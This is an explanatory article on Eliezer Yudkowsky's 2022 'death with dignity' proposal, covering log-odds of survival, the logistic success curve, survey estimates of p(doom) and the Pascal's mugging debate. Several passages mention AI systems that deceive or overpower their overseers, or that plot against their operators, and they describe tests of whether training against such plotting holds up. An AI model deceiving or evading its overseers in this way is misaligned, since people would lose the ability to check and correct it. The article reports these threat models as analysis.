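# Measuring AI safety progress in log-odds of survival when catastrophe seems near-certain

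## The 2022 proposal and what it was answering

On 1 April 2022, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "death with dignity" as a way of thinking for people who believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky has argued for more than two decades that machines more intelligent than people would be dangerous. He suggested that people who expect catastrophe judge their work by how far it raises humanity's log-odds of survival, rather than by whether it will save the world, since in his view it would not. He called a contribution to these log-odds "dignity". The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio.

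He made the proposal in the name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit he co-founded that works on the danger from advanced AI. It has mainly worked on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because people can check and correct a system weaker than themselves. MIRI's researchers worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any mental work a human can, and about the stronger systems that might follow and might deceive or overpower the people checking them.

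A person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe is called p(doom), and survival probability is one minus that figure. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) records that Yudkowsky dislikes people swapping these numbers. He would rather they name the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction, because that shows more about how they expect things to work.

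### How the phrase arose in 2021

The phrase came out of a chat session in early September 2021, when Yudkowsky invited a group of people, most of them writing anonymously, to ask him about AGI. MIRI published an edited transcript that November. One participant asked how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. Yudkowsky said he didn't know, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. People could hope for a miracle, by which he meant a surprise that makes the problem easier than his model predicts, and they could prepare for one without knowing what it would be. He thought such preparation probably looks like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the course of events that a person's best model of the world predicts.

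Another participant asked whether the problem was technical or social, and Yudkowsky replied that it was technical. He thought the first company to build AGI would have about three months to two years before someone else built one too. It could prevent that only with a system powerful enough to stop the others, and nobody would know how to align such a system in time. If the leading companies held back, they would only gain a delay.

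Someone then asked what dying with more dignity would involve in practice. Yudkowsky mentioned persuading AGI developers to keep their research closed, and getting them to coordinate if more than one had an AGI. He also thought national-security officials might convince their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code is as bad as a full nuclear launch. He was not sure anyone could do these things, and he thought none of them would save humanity without progress on alignment.

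Over the following months Yudkowsky kept using the word with other researchers to rank failures. One example comes from a conversation with Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which MIRI published on 29 November 2021. Suppose a developer wants to train a system not to plot against its operators. A careful developer trains it in simple situations and holds back more complicated ones to test whether the training carries over. Yudkowsky considered it less dignified to train on the held-back situations too, which spoils the test, and less dignified still to run the test, see bad behaviour and carry on. He ranked lowest the developer who has no such test because the idea never came up, and he described all of these as ways to die.

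By early 2022, "dignity" already meant something like competence while failing, and it came in degrees, but it had no unit of measurement.

### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky published the proposal on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum he founded, under the title "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The post opens with a short summary and an argument, followed by a definition of dignity. The rest is a six-part exchange in which Yudkowsky answers an imaginary reader's questions. He makes four separate claims, about the facts, motivation, measurement and honesty.

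Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. He wrote that MIRI had not solved it, but at least knew that it hadn't. He gave the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's schemes no chance of working in time. He expected Chris Olah's research on what goes on inside neural networks to produce, at best, a tentative warning that some system might be planning to deceive its makers. Managers would ask what to do about the warning, nobody would know, and the project would continue because rivals were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He only sketched this conclusion, which he had reached elsewhere, and his reasoning is in the long transcripts from the previous winter.

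The proposal was a response to the harm that a forecast like that does to morale. When survival is very unlikely, Yudkowsky wrote, people may struggle to keep working, "since doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%" (both figures are rounded). He was speaking partly of himself. He had worked hardest when he thought the chance was nearer 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He described his remedy as first of all a change of emotional stance, in which people attach their feelings to making a slightly better effort, which they can achieve, instead of to a rescue they will probably not see.

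Yudkowsky measured dignity "over humanity's log odds of survival", and counted a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival as adding one bit, which is one doubling of the odds. On this scale, a step from 1% to about 2% counts the same as a step from 33% to 50%. He had a practical reason as well as an emotional one for using this measure. He argued that if his model turned out to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier, humanity's ability to take advantage of this would depend on how well it had been doing beforehand. He added that nobody should rely on this happening, since surprises in a hard technical field more often make things worse.

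Most of the questions and answers concern the honesty claim. The imaginary reader proposes acting as though a clever scheme will work, since everyone is dead otherwise. Yudkowsky says no, because that means leaving the real world for one that is easier to save. He also rejects telling the public that all is well to keep people calm and resources flowing, arguing that people who have lied to others cannot coordinate with them when a real chance appears. He rules out running through the streets wailing too, because it would make a true belief look foolish by association. In all three answers, his rule is to keep believing what the evidence supports, however grim, and to say so plainly.

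In ordinary English, "death with dignity" suggests a patient who accepts death, and the phrase is a common name for assisted dying. Yudkowsky had an imaginary reader ask first whether he meant accepting death. He called that reading ridiculous, since acceptance would not improve the log-odds of survival.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% can still measure projects in log-odds and refuse to plan around convenient falsehoods. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the facts may find the talk of dying unmotivating. The motivational claim depends most on the forecast, because the problem of going "from 0% to 0%" arises only for people who think the chance of survival is very small.

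### What was a joke

The post drew more than 500 comments and a reply from Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety and thought the framing was bad for morale. Many readers could not tell how much of it Yudkowsky meant, partly because of its April 1 date and partly because of his last answer. There the imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" before calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate.

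Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, settled the question in a comment within a week. He showed the comment to Yudkowsky and Soares before posting it, and both endorsed it. As far as he knew, only the title and the last answer were jokes. The answer was a joke because it half-pretends that everything before it is one. The title was a joke because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of keeping up one's spirits is a strategy. The rest stated Yudkowsky's views with no more than his usual hyperbole, and phrases such as "0% probability" were colloquial, not exact. Bensinger then listed several possible meanings of the title and marked each one true or false.

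| What the title might mean | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, mostly think humanity's chance is very low, and MIRI will act accordingly | True of a plurality of them, though not very different from much of MIRI's past |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5% | False, going by a survey he had run a year earlier |
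| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False; MIRI does not dictate people's estimates or how they motivate themselves |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk from AI | "False, obviously" |
| MIRI is making pessimism part of its identity and would ignore good news | "False, obviously" |

On the first row, he recalled that Soares had reportedly put the chance of adequate safeguards at only 5% as early as 2014. Soares later raised his estimate to double digits, impressed by the spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico, and then lowered it again. So the leadership's gloom in 2022 was deeper than before but not new.

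The denial that MIRI had given up fits the advice Bensinger gave further down the same thread. Another commenter had complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect nearly every approach to alignment to fail, and that people working on those approaches felt abandoned. Bensinger replied that he wanted people to try new approaches to alignment, above all ways to understand what happens inside AI models, and to work through the large disagreements in the field. He also wanted them to build research teams that could take advantage of a lucky break if one came.

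His evidence about the research team was the answers of five MIRI researchers, which he gave in the comment as 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, warning that so few replies might not represent the rest. The answers come from Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He had sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI, and 44 of them replied between 3 and 26 May 2021, almost a year before the post. Seventeen of the 117 worked at MIRI, and five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation. The figures answer his second question, which asked for the chance that the future as a whole would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The question did not mention extinction.

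Subtracting each answer from 100% gives only a rough chance of success (34%, 30%, 30%, 4% and 2%), because the question counts some survivable futures as failures and leaves out some catastrophes. A future in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had is a failure, but a catastrophe that follows from an AI doing exactly what a malicious owner wants is not. Small changes in how the question is read could also change the numbers a good deal. The respondent who answered 96% said the figure might be more like 85% if deployers who simply did not care were not counted as having an intention that the AI betrayed.

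Bensinger used the five answers to rebut the claim that everyone at MIRI gives humanity less than a 5% chance. They are enough for that, since a single dissenting researcher would disprove the claim and three of the five gave much higher chances. He also thought that the range of views had not changed much in the year since. The answers cannot establish what the typical MIRI researcher believed, because twelve people at the institute either did not reply or did not name their employer.

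The survey results show that MIRI was an outlier. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger reported a mean of 80% on this question at MIRI, against about 28% among respondents who named another organisation. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Bensinger suspected that some respondents had followed an earlier online argument of his, or knew that he took the risk seriously, and had answered accordingly. A separate survey of 75 researchers from the same period, with a differently worded question, found a mean of 23% and a median of 10%.

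### Near-certainty among other estimates

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are just as far apart. Axios reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as almost 100%. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly and 10% if it advances fast. Even among the 59 people in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), most of whom had already concluded that the danger deserves full-time work, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and only nine answered 70% or more.

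## How log-odds work at very low chances of survival

People usually write a probability as a number between 0 and 1, and at the bottom of that range very small chances lie so close together that they look alike. Log-odds spread them out. If p is the probability of survival, the log-odds L are the base-2 logarithm of the odds:

L = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 1% chance about −6.6 and a 99% chance about +6.6. One bit is one unit on this scale, and losing a bit halves the odds just as gaining one doubles them. Solving the equation for p gives the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability:

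p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L))

The graph of p against L is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve, a phrase he had already used in a 2017 dialogue about computer security. In the 2022 post he placed humanity in the curve's "basement", where L is so far below zero that even a large change in L barely moves p.

### What one bit does

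| Chance before | Odds before | Log-odds before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Each row adds the same amount on the log-odds scale, but the gain in percentage points is about 167 times larger at 50% than at 0.1%. One bit turns a survival chance of p into 2p/(1 + p). When p is tiny, 1 + p is almost exactly 1, so one bit almost doubles the chance. At 50%, one bit raises the chance by only a third, to about 67%. At 90%, it hardly changes the chance of survival, though it nearly halves the chance of catastrophe, from 10% to 5.3%.

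Doubling our chances of survival is nearly equal to gaining one bit only when those chances are very low. Doubling a 0.1% chance takes 1.001 bits, and doubling a 10% chance takes 1.17. Going from 40% to 80% takes about 2.6 bits, and no finite number of bits can raise a 50% chance to 100%. Yudkowsky treated the two as equal, which is accurate enough for the chances he had in mind.

The slope of the curve of survival probability against log-odds is p(1 − p) per unit of natural log-odds, or about 0.69 × p(1 − p) per bit. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, so the curve is about 250 times steeper at 50% than at 0.1%. Yudkowsky relied on this when he wrote that an all-out effort is most worthwhile when the curve is steeper. He was counting in percentage points there, since a bit is the same size everywhere on the log-odds scale.

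Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 50% takes about ten bits, because each bit doubles the odds and ten doublings multiply the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 1,024. With each added bit, the chance goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.1%, 6.0%, 11.4%, 20.4%, 33.9% and 50.6%. The first five bits add three percentage points, and the last five add more than 47. If ten projects supplied one bit each, the last five would not deserve sole credit for those 47 points, because removing any of the ten would lower the chance from 50.6% to 33.9%. Each project therefore adds about 17 points when the other nine exist and a tenth of a point on its own.

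### From evidence to effort

Yudkowsky recommended log-odds as a scale for weighing evidence long before he applied them to dignity. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In its odds form, a person multiplies their earlier odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Yudkowsky (2016) concluded in *Bayes' rule* that evidence twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false always adds one bit, whatever the person believed before. Several pieces of evidence add up in the same way if they are independent.

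One of his examples is a screening test for HIV in a population where about 1 person in 100,000 has the virus. A positive result is about 500 times as likely for an infected person as for an uninfected one. In bits, the starting log-odds are about −16.6 and a positive result adds about 9, which leaves −7.6, or a chance of roughly 0.5%. So a person who tests positive is still very unlikely to have the virus, even though the test is good.

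Log-odds also distinguish gaps that look the same in percentages. One in a million and 1% are about one percentage point apart, as are 10% and 11%. Yudkowsky put the first gap at about 13.3 bits and the second at about 0.15 bits. These figures measure how much evidence a person would need to move from one belief to the other.

A probability of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity and a probability of exactly 1 has log-odds of plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can change either one. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that 0 and 1 should therefore not count as probabilities. Doubling a true zero leaves it at zero, and the figures in his phrase "from 0% to 0%" are rounded, which hides large differences. A 0.4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both round to 0%, but the first is about 8 bits short of even odds and the second is about 20 bits short.

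Crediting a safety project with a fixed number of bits assumes that it multiplies the odds of survival by about the same factor whether the chance started at 0.1% or 10%. Bayes' rule guarantees that evidence worth one bit to a sceptic is also worth one bit to a believer, but no theorem guarantees the same for research, which changes the outcome itself and not just someone's opinion about it.

### Why the curve might be logistic

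Thomas Kwa, commenting under the 2022 post, described a model in which that assumption holds. Suppose humanity solves alignment if the quality of its research exceeds some threshold T, and survives if it solves alignment. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be, so its quality is uncertain, with an average of μ. Suppose also that the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that resembles the normal distribution but gives more weight to extreme values. Its scale, s, measures how wide the bell is. Work on alignment raises μ. The chance that quality exceeds the threshold is then

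p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ − T)/s))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. This is the logistic function again. Dividing p by 1 − p leaves odds of e^((μ − T)/s), and taking the natural logarithm gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (μ − T)/s

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts the result to bits. The formula subtracts the threshold T from μ, so raising μ by one unit adds about 1.44/s bits whatever the value of T. Two people who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore agree on a project's value in bits, as long as they agree on s and on how far the project raises μ. Discovering that the problem is harder than people thought raises T, which removes as many bits as an equal fall in μ.

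Nothing about alignment requires the distribution to be logistic. According to *Logistic regression is not fucked*, there is no clear theoretical reason to prefer a logistic distribution to a normal one when modeling yes-or-no outcomes, and the choice seldom matters in practice because the two curves look essentially the same. That is good advice for most data, which lie near the middle of the curve, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns the far end. The table below compares the two distributions at the same standard deviation. For each distance between average quality and the threshold, it gives the chance of success and the bits gained by raising average quality by one standard deviation.

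| Threshold above average, in standard deviations | Chance if logistic | Bits gained if logistic | Chance if normal | Bits gained if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 2.6 | 16% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.6 | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.43% | 2.6 | 0.13% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 2.6 | 0.003% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 2.6 | 0.00003% | 6.8 |

At one or two standard deviations, the choice between a logistic and a normal model makes little difference. At five, the logistic model gives a chance of survival about 400 times higher, and the same improvement in research is worth 2.6 bits under the logistic model and 6.8 under the normal. Under a normal distribution, then, a pessimist should credit a project with more bits than an optimist would, whereas under a logistic distribution they would agree.

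Other distributions have the opposite effect. If very good surprises are common enough that the chance of success is inversely proportional to the square of the distance to the threshold, moving from 10 units away to 9 adds about 0.3 bits, but moving from 100 to 99 adds only about 0.03. Work far from the threshold would then be worth very little even in bits.

Some kinds of work may also have a ceiling on quality. Suppose quality is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 10, and the threshold for success is 12. The chance of success is zero, and raising the range by one unit, to between 1 and 11, leaves it at zero and adds no bits. Yudkowsky said that Paul Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. If he meant this literally, improving them slightly would add no bits, but if he meant that the chance was very small, improving them could still add some.

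People are often unsure which model is right, which also weakens the rule that a given amount of work adds the same number of bits at any starting point. Someone who gives 90% weight to a view on which the chance of survival is 0.01%, and 10% weight to a view on which it is 10%, has an overall estimate of about 1%. A project that would add one bit on either view raises that estimate to about 1.84%, a gain of 0.88 bits, nearly all of it from the more hopeful view. An average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve, so the rule holds only roughly for anyone with mixed views.

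### When bits from different projects add up

Even accurate figures for each project do not always add up to the total. Bits add when several steps must all go right. Yudkowsky's story about a warning inside DeepMind has this form, since the warning helps only if somebody knows how to build a safer system and rival companies do not press ahead. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of detecting the danger in time, a 10% chance of knowing a remedy if they do, and a 10% chance that rivals then hold back. The chance that all three happen is 0.1%.

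A project that raises the chance of detection to 20% doubles the total chance of survival to 0.2%. A second project that raises the chance of a remedy to 20% doubles it again, to 0.4%. Because these gains multiply, they add in bits, about one for each project.

A single step can add only a limited number of bits, though. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 100% multiplies the total chance by ten, which is about 3.3 bits, and further work on detection then adds nothing. To bring the total to 50%, each of the three steps would need a chance of about 79%. The value of detection research today is therefore a poor guide to its value once detection is reliable.

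Bits don't simply add when projects open separate routes to survival. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and two teams pursue unrelated approaches to alignment, either of which would be enough by itself. Each approach has a 0.1% chance of working, so either team alone would double humanity's chance, a gain of one bit. Together they raise it to about 0.3%, because small chances of independent successes very nearly add. That is a gain of about 1.6 bits, whereas adding the two teams' bits would give 2 bits and a chance of 0.4%. Each team's gain also depends on the order in which they start, since the second team raises the chance from 0.2% to 0.3%, which is only about 0.6 bits.

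Overlap between teams' work can shrink the total further. If two teams would find the same flaw in the same training method, the second adds almost nothing, even if its work would have been valuable without the first. But a tool that helps every approach, such as a reliable way to see what an AI model is planning, could double each approach's chance of success and so add a full bit, however many approaches there are.

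Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would die if enough people contributed enough bits, but he expected only a handful of projects to add a few more bits, with bad news making the situation worse in the meantime. Three bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.8%. The effect of adding more projects depends heavily on how they combine. Ten projects that each double the odds in turn would raise 0.1% to about 50%. If each project instead opens a separate route to survival with a 0.1% chance of working, ten would raise it to about 1.1%, and reaching 50% would take nearly 700.

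## The objection that going from 0% to 0% is futile

Several readers of the 2022 post asked why anyone should spend years raising a tiny chance of survival to one that is still tiny. Some objected that the gain is too small, since doubling a one-in-a-million chance changes the outcome in one case out of a million. Others thought the effort could do more elsewhere. One commenter saw nothing dignified in doing everything possible when none of it had a real prospect of working. This commenter thought people who believe the forecast should get whatever other value they can from the time left, even if it has nothing to do with AI. Another noted that humanity has a better chance of averting some of the other dangers it faces. Yudkowsky accepted a further complaint, that nobody can feel moved by a gain from 0% to 0%, and answered it by talking about dignity.

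### The merchant drones

Yudkowsky had made the objection himself in 2017, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about computer security between an investor, Amber, and a security expert, Coral. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build "merchant drones", which would fly around poor countries buying and selling goods and use machine learning to set prices. She worries that thieves could trick the drones into handing over cash. The head of the company, Mr. Topaz, has told her that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone. The company plans to start thinking about security once it has a prototype and a small market.

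Coral concludes from this answer that the company has no hope of building a secure product. Topaz pictures how the drones will work but never how an attacker might break them. A new kind of system that people will attack needs someone with a security mindset, the habit of finding shaky assumptions in the case for a system's safety before anyone has found an attack. Coral thinks this person would have to be a co-founder, because an outside adviser would need to win an argument over every inconvenient measure.

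Amber begs Coral not to give up, since raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would do a great deal of good. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points in that way. She puts the odds against Topaz's success at 1,000,000 to 1. If she were very polite and got him to accept a few tips despite his pride, she might quintuple his chances, which would make the odds 200,000 to 1. In percentages, that is a move "from 0.0% to 0.0%". Her advice is to "give up on what can't be salvaged". A project that started with a 15% chance would be on a better part of the curve, and it could make sense to look for ways to raise its chance to 30% or 80%.

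On the scale that Yudkowsky proposed five years later, Coral's tips would be worth about 2.3 bits of dignity. The same gain would take a company from 15% to about 47%, but reaching the 10% that Amber hopes for would take nearly 17 bits. The 2017 dialogue recommends walking away, while the 2022 post uses the same curve and recommends carrying on.

### Whether a planet is different from a company

One way to reconcile them is that investors can replace a doomed company with a better one, but nobody can replace the planet. Coral does suggest a replacement to Amber. She says that countries that need secure drones will have to get them from a project Topaz does not lead, and suggests that Amber try to start one under someone real experts trust.

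The rest of the dialogue weakens this answer. A safer rival would have to beat Topaz to market even though Coral expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. Amber's friends in venture capital can't tell a security expert from a convincing talker, so they would probably put someone like Topaz in charge. The competition might also make Topaz rush, which could cut his chance of building a secure system by a factor of ten, again from 0.0% to 0.0%. When Amber asks what she should do, Coral says she doesn't know. Amber ends up in roughly the same position as Yudkowsky in 2022, caring about an outcome but seeing no good way to achieve it.

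Having only one planet also doesn't determine how people should spend their time. Someone who can't save the world can still pay for malaria nets or enjoy the next ten years. People who stay in AI safety can still switch projects, and Yudkowsky was making that sort of choice when he gave Christiano's schemes no chance of working in time.

The size of the stakes explains more. Suppose secure drones would be worth $10 billion to the countries that got them. Coral's tips raise the chance of this by about four in a million, which is worth $40,000 on average. That would justify an afternoon of an expert's time, but not a year. Coral does agree to talk to Topaz, remarking that she is a character in a dialogue and so gives up little by trying. If the survival of humanity were at stake instead of $10 billion, the same change in probability might justify a career. This reading makes the two texts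 consistent, but the 2022 advice then has to assume that a very small chance of a very large good is worth pursuing, which the advice about drones does not.

Yudkowsky's own conduct gives the objection some weight. He had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely and the curve was steep, and by 2022 he was trying a little less hard. A person with limited energy has good reason to work hardest on the steep part. But his effort fell only a little, even though each bit of log-odds now added less than a hundredth as many percentage points to the chance of survival. That makes sense if he still thought the smaller gain was worth more than anything else he could do with the time.

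### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so raising their chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves about 8 million lives in expectation. The increase saves nobody in 999 cases out of 1,000 and everybody in the remaining case.

Whether raising a tiny chance of survival does more good than the alternatives depends on how many people it takes. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together double a 0.1% chance of survival. Each person's share is about 820 expected lives. Someone who instead gives $400,000 to malaria charities over a career, at roughly $5,000 a life, saves about 80. If the starting chance were 0.01%, the two careers would save about the same number of lives in expectation, and if it were one in a million, the safety worker's share would be less than one life. The doubling is the most doubtful assumption,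 because nobody knows whether 10,000 people could achieve it.

A sceptic commenting under the 2022 post similarly argued that spending $10 billion to lower the chance of 10 billion deaths by one in 10,000 is worse value than malaria nets, because it comes to $10,000 for each expected life saved. This calculation leaves out the people who would never be born if the catastrophe happened.

However, the forecast also reduces the value of the alternatives. If AI is likely to kill everyone within a few decades, a child saved by a malaria net gains only the years until then. One reader of the post estimated that the healthy years their donations bought were worth about 40% of what they had thought. With that discount, the chance at which the two careers are equally valuable falls from 0.01% to about 0.004%.

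Work on other threats to humanity loses even more of its value. Suppose the chance of surviving AI is 0.1%, and there is a 1% chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone first. Removing the pandemic risk raises the chance of surviving both from 0.099% to 0.1%, a gain of about 0.014 bits, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone the work had saved. Doubling the chance of surviving AI would add about 100 times as much probability. Work on pandemics would still give people the years before an AI catastrophe, but switching to a more tractable danger does not solve the problem for someone who wants humanity to last.

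### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying small chances by large stakes can also lead to absurd conclusions. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost even if the chance of winning it is small. Yudkowsky later devised a version without an infinite reward, called Pascal's mugging, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published one in a journal. In Bostrom's version, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a quintillion days of happiness in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the stranger can keep raising the offer until the multiplication favours handing over the wallet. Most people think handing it over is a mistake, so they distrust any argument that multiplies a small chance by large stakes.

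People who work on AI safety have often replied that the comparison to Pascal's mugging fails because p(doom) is not tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, rejects this reply because the relevant probability is the chance that a person's own action averts the catastrophe. Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and that a stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for a wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the coin.

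Yudkowsky's forecast is the extreme case for the futility objection, since it makes catastrophe almost certain and the chance of preventing it tiny. Thornley thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI safety in practice, because events are still unsettled and most people are only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI laboratory. That does little to answer the objection for someone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, the world would gain perhaps a year.

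Another difference from the mugging counts against safety work. The stranger in the story either fixes the coin or does nothing, but a safety project can make things worse, as a rival drone company might have done. One reader of Thornley's argument noted that most people in the field think some respected projects increase the danger, but disagree about which ones. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, a project can lower it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Measured in bits, though, halving the chance does as much harm as doubling it does good.

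### One person's share of a joint effort

In the example of 10,000 careers, each person has about a one-in-ten-million chance of making the difference between survival and extinction. People act on similarly small chances. In a reasonably close election with ten million voters, each voter has between a one-in-ten-million and a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots still train for engine failure. An Effective Altruism Forum contributor who collected examples like these proposed that nobody should call a chance of one in a million or more a Pascal's mugging.

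A rule against acting on chances below a fixed level has strange results when people act together. According to *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, such a rule could require one person to refuse a project but 100 people to accept it, because their combined chance is about 100 times larger. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a commenter applied similar reasoning to a single person, arguing that someone who can take many actions that add up to a significant change is in a different position from someone deciding once whether to give a stranger their wallet.

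These replies address the smallness of an individual's share. They don't help if the whole effort has only a tiny chance of success, which was the sceptic's point under the 2022 post. A voter can think of the vote as a contribution to a large group with a good chance of deciding the election, and a researcher who gives humanity a 30% chance of solving alignment can think the same way. But if it is extremely unlikely that anybody will solve alignment, the whole group is in the position of Pascal with the mugger, and acting on the group's chance instead of one's own makes no difference.

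Another commenter on the mugging problem proposed discounting a chance of preventing extinction once it is so small that humanity could not get enough such chances to make success reasonably likely. The result of this test depends heavily on how many bits are available. Ten doublings of the odds, starting from 0.1%, would pass, but the few bits that Yudkowsky expected would not.

### What Yudkowsky had said about tiny chances

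Yudkowsky was in an awkward position to defend work on a tiny chance, because he had spent years rejecting that kind of argument. In a 2013 essay on Pascal's wager, he disowned all "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when it comes to existential risk". He thought that anyone who plans their life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge benefit will almost certainly fail, and that such reasoning never works in real life unless the person has also underestimated the chance.

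Yudkowsky's main example was a 1930s conversation in which the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a remote possibility, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. Yudkowsky thought that Fermi should have had a higher number, rather than multiplying his ten percent by the stakes, because nothing in the physics of the day made chain reactions unlikely. He thought people who worry about the world should not chase tiny chances, or convince themselves out of modesty that their chances are tiny.

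In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was usually willing to drop a one-time probability of 0.1% from his calculations, and that he would feel uneasy building his life around even a 10% chance. In a related exchange, a critic alleged that a talk in support of MIRI had relied on a one-in-2,000 chance of saving the world. Yudkowsky promised to disown the argument if it had, since he did not take on long projects at such odds. The talk's figure was actually about 7%, which he compared to the chances on which sensible people start companies.

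By 2022 the forecast had changed. The sceptic wrote that people had been right to dismiss the comparison with Pascal's mugging on the grounds that an AI catastrophe was not that improbable, but that the comparison was "entirely appropriate" if the chance of averting the catastrophe was as small as Yudkowsky now suggested. Another reader was confused because they had understood people at MIRI to oppose this kind of reasoning.

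Bensinger answered that the rule against tiny probabilities was meant for choosing between projects. It makes sense to ignore supervolcanoes when engineered diseases are much more likely to cause extinction, but he didn't think this meant that people with a 1 in 100 chance of survival should play sudoku and watch Netflix until they die. He accepted that some chances are too small to work for, such as 1 in a number with far more zeros than the universe has atoms, even if hard work might multiply that chance by five. He had made up the 1 in 100 figure, but he thought a chance that size was far too high for humanity to give up.

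When asked for a threshold, the sceptic suggested about 1 in 1,000, in order to give less weight to events so unlikely that people would expect to see one less than once in human history. The sceptic also offered to withdraw the objection if the chance of success was still above 1%, so the dispute was about chances well below that. Yudkowsky never said how far below 1% he put the chance of success. The closest he came in the post was to say that a hopeless scheme might look "more like 0.1% than 0". That figure matches the sceptic's threshold, and Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that he would normally drop chances of that size.

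The 2013 essay does contain a defence he could use. In it, he rejects any rule about high stakes that would doom a planet that really was in trouble. A rule against working on chances below 0.1% fails that test. He also wrote that there is nothing wrong with making a small individual contribution to a large effort. By his definition, an argument becomes Pascal's wager only if the overall chance of a good outcome is tiny and people use the size of the payoff to stop anyone asking whether another risk deserves the effort. He was not doing that in 2022, since he had an answer to that question.

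But the essay also assumed that people who looked would find medium-sized chances of reducing existential risk, and so would never need to rely on tiny ones. By 2022 he no longer believed that about AI. Either he had changed his mind about small probabilities or he thought the true chance was larger than his rhetoric suggested, and he didn't say which.

### Whether tiny chances should count at all

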